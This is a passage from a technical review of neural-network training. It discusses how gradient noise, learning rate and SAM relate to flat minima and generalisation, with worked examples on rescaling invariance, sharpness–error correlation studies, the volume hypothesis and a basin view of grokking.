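Suppose a run with little noise throughout has a test error of 10%. Adding noise only early in training lowers the error to 8%, and adding it only late lowers it to 9%. If the two effects add up, a run with both has an error of 7%. If early noise already provides the benefit of late noise, the error stays at 8%.

Several results favour the view that late noise can replace early noise. On CIFAR-10, post-local SGD recovered the accuracy of small-batch training although the first half of the run used large batches, which produce less noise. Raising a low learning rate after 200 epochs gave a network about as good as one trained at the higher rate from the start. In the language models, the loss curves converged regardless of the earlier batch size. Using SAM only late in training gave nearly all the benefit of using it throughout.

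Gu and colleagues argue that a gap between small and large batches can open early, when the learning rate is very high, and that local SGD cannot prevent this and can only reduce the gap after the rate has fallen. On this view, the effects of early and late noise add up, at least in part. This is consistent with the small late gains on ImageNet, which were 0.3 points for Gu and colleagues and only 0.1 points in one of the experiments by Lin and colleagues with a batch size of 8,192.

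The learning rate of the late phase probably explains much of the difference. At a low rate, noise can push the weights along the floor of a valley, but it can hardly change the basin or features established early in training. That would explain why no low rate matched an initial rate just above the convergence threshold, and why the low-rate run with patches still did poorly on images without them. If the rate rises again, the weights can leave the region, and the late phase can undo the effects of the early one.

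In the reverse order, with noise first and a low-noise phase after it, the benefit of the noise usually lasts, as in Keskar's runs that began with small batches and finished with large ones. The 200-epoch repair of a learning rate that was too high also shows that useful noise can come after the first few epochs, as long as it comes before the final drop in the rate. The benefit of noise therefore depends less on the epoch than on how much the weights can still move when it is applied.

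## Whether flatness is what lowers test error

Small batches, high learning rates and SAM all tend to take the weights to flatter places, either in another basin or further along the same one. Most versions of both explanations assume that flatness itself lowers test error. Kaddour and colleagues' graph network gives a reason to doubt this, since weight averaging improved it without making it any flatter.

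### The same function at a sharper point

Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged, because of the rescaling symmetry described earlier, but it changes the shape of the loss around the weights. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to argue that flatness alone cannot explain generalisation.

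In the two-weight network with loss ½(uv − 1)², rescaling the weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) raises the curvature along the outgoing weight v from 1 to 100 and lowers the curvature along the incoming weight u from 1 to 0.01. The sharpness rises from 2 to about 100. Dinh and colleagues proved that almost any minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer has a copy that computes the same function and is as sharp as one likes. So if one solution generalises better than another, the better one has a copy that is sharper than the other solution. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues of the Hessian large at once.

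Measuring flatness by volume fails in the opposite way, by making all non-trivial minima of a ReLU network equally flat. In the two-weight network, the loss is below 0.005 wherever uv lies between 0.9 and 1.1. This band narrows as u grows, but its area between u = 1 and u = U is 0.2 ln U, which increases without limit as U grows. Dinh and colleagues showed that every non-trivial minimum of a ReLU network lies in such a region of infinite volume, so volume cannot distinguish between these minima.

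The objection shows that a sharp solution can generalise well but, as Qiao and Wang point out, not that a flat solution can generalise badly. Rescaling cannot make a solution arbitrarily flat, because u² + v² never falls below 2 on the curve uv = 1. One way round the objection would be to compare two functions using the flattest rescaled copy of each.

An optimiser is also more likely to settle at some rescaled copies of a network than at others. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent can stay at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1), where the sharpness is five times the stability limit of 20. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) rescaled a network's weights midway through training. The sharpness spiked and SGD left the set of solutions with zero training error. The sharpness then fell quickly while the network returned to nearly the same function. The paper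 suggests that rescaling had moved the weights into an "unnatural" region.

That is a fair defence when one optimiser trained all the networks, but it is weaker when the optimisers differ, because each may favour its own scale of weights. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that the rescaling problem arises often in such comparisons. Part of any difference in sharpness between two optimisers may then come from weight scalings that leave the network's function, and so its test error, unchanged.

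### Measures that rescaling cannot change

The main reply to Dinh and colleagues is adaptive sharpness, introduced in *ASAM* (2021), which allows larger changes to larger weights. If each weight may change by up to 0.1, the worst change at (1, 1) raises uv to 1.21 and the loss to 0.022, while the worst change at (10, 0.1) raises uv to 10.1 × 0.2 = 2.02 and the loss to 0.52. If each weight may instead change by up to 10% of its own size, the worst change raises uv to 1.21 at both points, so the two copies are equally sharp.

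*Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) defines a single-layer flatness measure that stays the same under rescaling. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) measures flatness after treating all rescaled or reordered copies of a network as one point, and proves links between this measure and generalisation.

In classification, sharpness can also fall without any change in predictions, because cross-entropy keeps falling as a network becomes more confident. Take a model with one weight w, a single example with input 1, and logistic loss. At w = 5, lowering the weight by 10% raises the loss by 0.0043. At w = 10, it raises the loss by only 0.00008. The model predicts the same class at both points, but its adaptive sharpness is about 55 times lower at w = 10. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the network's outputs by their spread before computing the loss.

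*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) considers invariance to rescaling necessary but not sufficient for a useful measure of sharpness. Many measures are invariant, but some follow test error more closely than others.

### Flatness compared with test error

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a counterexample in networks whose weights had not been rescaled. They trained image classifiers with SAM and with ordinary training, at batch sizes of 128 and 1,024. All the networks fitted every training image and used the same penalty on large weights, along with group normalisation, which doesn't depend on the other images in the batch. The researchers measured the highest rise in loss within a given distance of the trained weights, averaged over groups of 128 images.

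Training with SAM and a large batch gave a flatter solution than ordinary training with a small batch, but also a higher test error (6.80% against 6.17% on CIFAR-10, and 28.31% against 25.06% on CIFAR-100). When both methods used the same batch size, the flatter solution had the lower test error. Flatness therefore tracked the effect of SAM but did not fully track the effect of batch size.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues then tested adaptive sharpness on a much larger scale in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023). They used a rank correlation that compares every pair of networks and equals 1 if the sharper network always has the higher test error and −1 if it always has the lower. If there are no ties, a value of 0.30 means that the sharper network has the higher test error in 65% of pairs.

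| Networks | What varied | Adaptive sharpness and test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Image alterations, weight penalty, random switching-off of parts | Correlation near zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, an image model, mostly fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, length of training, regularisation | Sharpness did not identify the best networks |
| 50 copies of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI | Random seed only | Correlation of at most 0.04 |
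| 200 ResNet-18s, CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, strength of SAM, image alterations | Strong within each recipe for altering images, but 0.30 or −0.36 overall |
| 200 vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | The same | No strong positive correlation, and −0.68 without correcting for output scale |

Some of the ImageNet networks had not fitted their training data closely, and away from a minimum the measure partly reflects the slope of the loss rather than its curvature. The CIFAR-10 experiments dealt with this by including only networks with at most 1% training error, but the overall correlation was still poor.

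The flatter CLIP networks did worse on unusual pictures, such as sketches. A high learning rate in fine-tuning leads to flatter solutions, but it also changes more of what the network learned from its much larger pretraining set. The BERT copies' errors on one set of sentences designed to expose shortcuts ranged from 45% to 95%, and sharpness explained almost none of this variation. In similar experiments described earlier, the cluster of linearly connected networks that a copy belonged to did predict such errors, so a basin can evidently matter for a reason other than its flatness.

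In the comparison most relevant to this dispute, among ResNets trained with the same image augmentations, flatter solutions had lower test error. But a higher learning rate also made the solutions flatter, so it could have reduced sharpness and test error separately.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also showed why no single measure of sharpness should work for all data. In a diagonal linear network, one rescaling-invariant measure of average sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, and the matching worst-case measure equals the largest absolute coefficient. The solution (2, 0, 0, 0) has an average sharpness of 2 and a worst-case sharpness of 2, while (1, 1, 1, 1) has 4 and 1. The first solution is flatter by the average measure and suits a problem where only a few inputs matter, while the second is flatter by the worst-case measure and suits a problem where all of them do.

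### Sharp solutions that generalise and flat ones that do not

Some functions may need sharper solutions. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) found that in artificial classification problems, a tighter boundary between the classes could increase sharpness even when the network generalised perfectly. In large experiments, training with a penalty on large weights, altered images or SAM often led to sharper minima, and these could coincide with lower test error and better-calibrated confidence. The SAM result fits poorly with the usual explanation that SAM works by finding flatter minima.

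In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) studied the effect of more training data. They trained one network on 60 MNIST images and another on all 60,000, and both fit the 60 images. To estimate the volume of the low-loss region around each network's weights, they moved the weights in 500 random directions and measured how far they could move them before the loss on those 60 images alone passed 0.1.

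The network trained on 60,000 images had the smaller volume, so it was the sharper solution for the small data set, but it was far more accurate on new images, at 97.7% against 67.5%. Training on the 60 images never reached such a solution. The researchers propose that these solutions occupy regions too small for an optimiser to find, and that adding data shrinks the large regions that generalise poorly until a better one is the largest left.

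Flatness was still a useful guide to test accuracy among solutions reachable by training on one data set. SAM and small batches found solutions with larger volumes and better test accuracy. Networks trained on extra images with wrong labels had smaller volumes and generalised worse, even when those images added only about 3% to the training set. Flatness can therefore help compare optimisers on the same data, even if it is not the reason a function generalises well.

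The opposite failure is a flat solution that generalises badly, as in Qiao and Wang's small networks that fit wrong labels at very low sharpness. When such a network fits n examples with outputs of size γ, its sharpness is at most a constant times

(n²γ + 1) × e^(−γ)

With 100 examples, this expression is about 4.5 at γ = 10 and 0.0004 at γ = 20.

Flatness does help where the network is uncertain, meaning where its outputs are small. Qiao and Wang proved that a flat solution cannot bend too much between the outermost uncertain regions. If it already generalises to some extent, its excess loss there shrinks roughly as n^(−2/5), where n is the number of training examples, so 32 times as many examples cut it to a quarter. In their experiments, gradient descent with a constant learning rate did not end at the flat, overfitted solutions, especially with many examples. The explanation must therefore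 include the optimiser's path as well as the flatness of the endpoint.

### Basins found because they are large

The volume hypothesis gives another explanation for the link between flatness and generalisation. If one region is twice as wide as another in each of 1,000 directions, its volume is 2^1000, or about 10^301, times as large. A process that picked good fits at random would almost always pick one from the wider region. According to the hypothesis, networks generalise because the architecture gives simple functions far more volume in weight space than complicated ones.

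Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, distinguish two main versions. In the strong version, training draws a network at random, with a probability that depends only on the starting distribution and the training loss. They think this version is probably false for real networks because such sampling would take unrealistically long and SGD's distribution is distorted at small scales.

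In the basin version, the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the share of the starting distribution that lies in its basin of attraction. If one basin holds 90% of the starting distribution and another 10%, nine runs in ten end in the first. Drawing the starting weights at random already samples basins in proportion to these shares, so the optimiser only has to be unbiased within each basin.

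This differs from basin selection as used here, in which the batch size or learning rate determines the basin. If the basin version held exactly, those settings could not change the probability of reaching each basin, so they would have to affect test error within a basin. However, Scherlis and Belrose suggest that Adam may generalise worse than SGD because it partly undoes the extra volume that the architecture gives to simple functions, and that SAM does the reverse. They also found that networks which overfit and generalised badly had smaller volumes around them, as the hypothesis predicts.

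A direct test is to compare gradient training with random sampling. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, did this for networks whose weights are each +1 or −1. Their basic network has 75,958 weights, so there are 2^75,958 possible networks, far too many to check. They instead estimated how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy, using a random walk that changes a few weights at a time. The walk avoids combinations already estimated to be common, and the estimates are reliable once it visits all combinations about equally often. Randomly sampling a network that fits every training example would almost certainly give the most common test accuracy among such networks.

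| MNIST training examples | Random sampling | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

The advantage of gradient descent fell from 30.2 points to 16.6 and then 13.5. Results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, were similar. For a deeper network on MNIST, however, the advantage fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data grow. This would explain why earlier studies with at most 32 examples rejected the hypothesis, while those with many more supported it.

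Measuring the advantage in percentage points makes the evidence for the hypothesis look somewhat stronger, because gaps tend to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. In the table, random sampling makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent when both have 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many when both have 600. But the ratio of random sampling's errors to SGD's falls from 1.6 to 1.4.

Full-batch gradient descent also had a higher average accuracy than SGD in 16 of the 18 comparisons, though often by less than the variation between runs. The advantage over random sampling therefore doesn't depend on batch noise, which counts against the idea that noise leads training to good basins. But the study used at most 600 examples, and its networks had weights of +1 and −1, so there were no smooth valleys for training to drift along. It can't show whether the advantage comes from basin selection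 or from convergence within a basin.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but generalises badly for a long time, then abruptly improves on new data while its training accuracy hardly changes. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, describe this as a move from a basin where the network memorises to one where it generalises. They trained two-layer networks on addition modulo a prime (modulo 53, for example, 50 + 10 equals 7).

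The local learning coefficient, λ, can be used to compare basins. As ε goes to zero, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. If all d weights matter independently, λ is d/2. In the two-weight network λ is only ½, because the width of the low-loss band is proportional to √ε. Rescaling doesn't change λ, so Dinh and colleagues' objection does not apply. In Bayesian statistics, when two basins fit n examples equally well, the one with the lower λ is more probable by a factor of about n^Δλ, where Δλ is the difference between their coefficients. With 1,000 examples and a difference of 2, the odds are about a million to one.

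Averaged over 100 runs, λ rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new sums climbed. The Hessian trace followed the same course until the network had generalised. After that, the trace rose while λ continued to fall, so the network was becoming sharper by ordinary curvature but flatter by λ.

Fan and colleagues also studied grokking in modular addition and found that the volume around the weights shrank steadily, even while test accuracy was flat. A falling λ is compatible with a shrinking volume because λ describes how the volume scales, not its size at a given loss. For example, if one region has volume ε² and another has volume 0.001 × ε, the second has the lower λ, but it is ten times smaller at ε = 0.01 and ten times larger at ε = 0.0001. The two studies also used different networks.

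In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and Petzka (2025) trained networks with a penalty that pushed them away from flat solutions, as measured by relative flatness. These networks generalised later, even on tasks where grokking does not usually happen. Because the experiment intervened on flatness, it is better evidence for flatness than a correlation. However, the delay shows more clearly that flatness speeds up generalisation than that networks need it to generalise.

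This evidence does not settle whether grokking crosses a barrier. Cullen and colleagues say they characterise which basin is statistically preferred and do not directly analyse the dynamics of SGD. Both λ and curvature describe the area around one point, so they would change in the same way whether the weights crossed a barrier or drifted along a single connected valley. The steady shrinkage that Fan and colleagues measured looks more like gradual movement than a jump, and they consider a random walk between minima inconsistent with evidence that networks progress steadily before they generalise.

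Grokking also involves only more training steps, with no change of batch size, learning rate or optimiser. If there were no barrier on the straight line between the network just before the improvement and the network after it, grokking would be convergence within a basin, in the sense of how far training gets. A barrier would support Cullen and colleagues' description, but an experimenter would still have to vary these settings to find out whether they affect the crossing.
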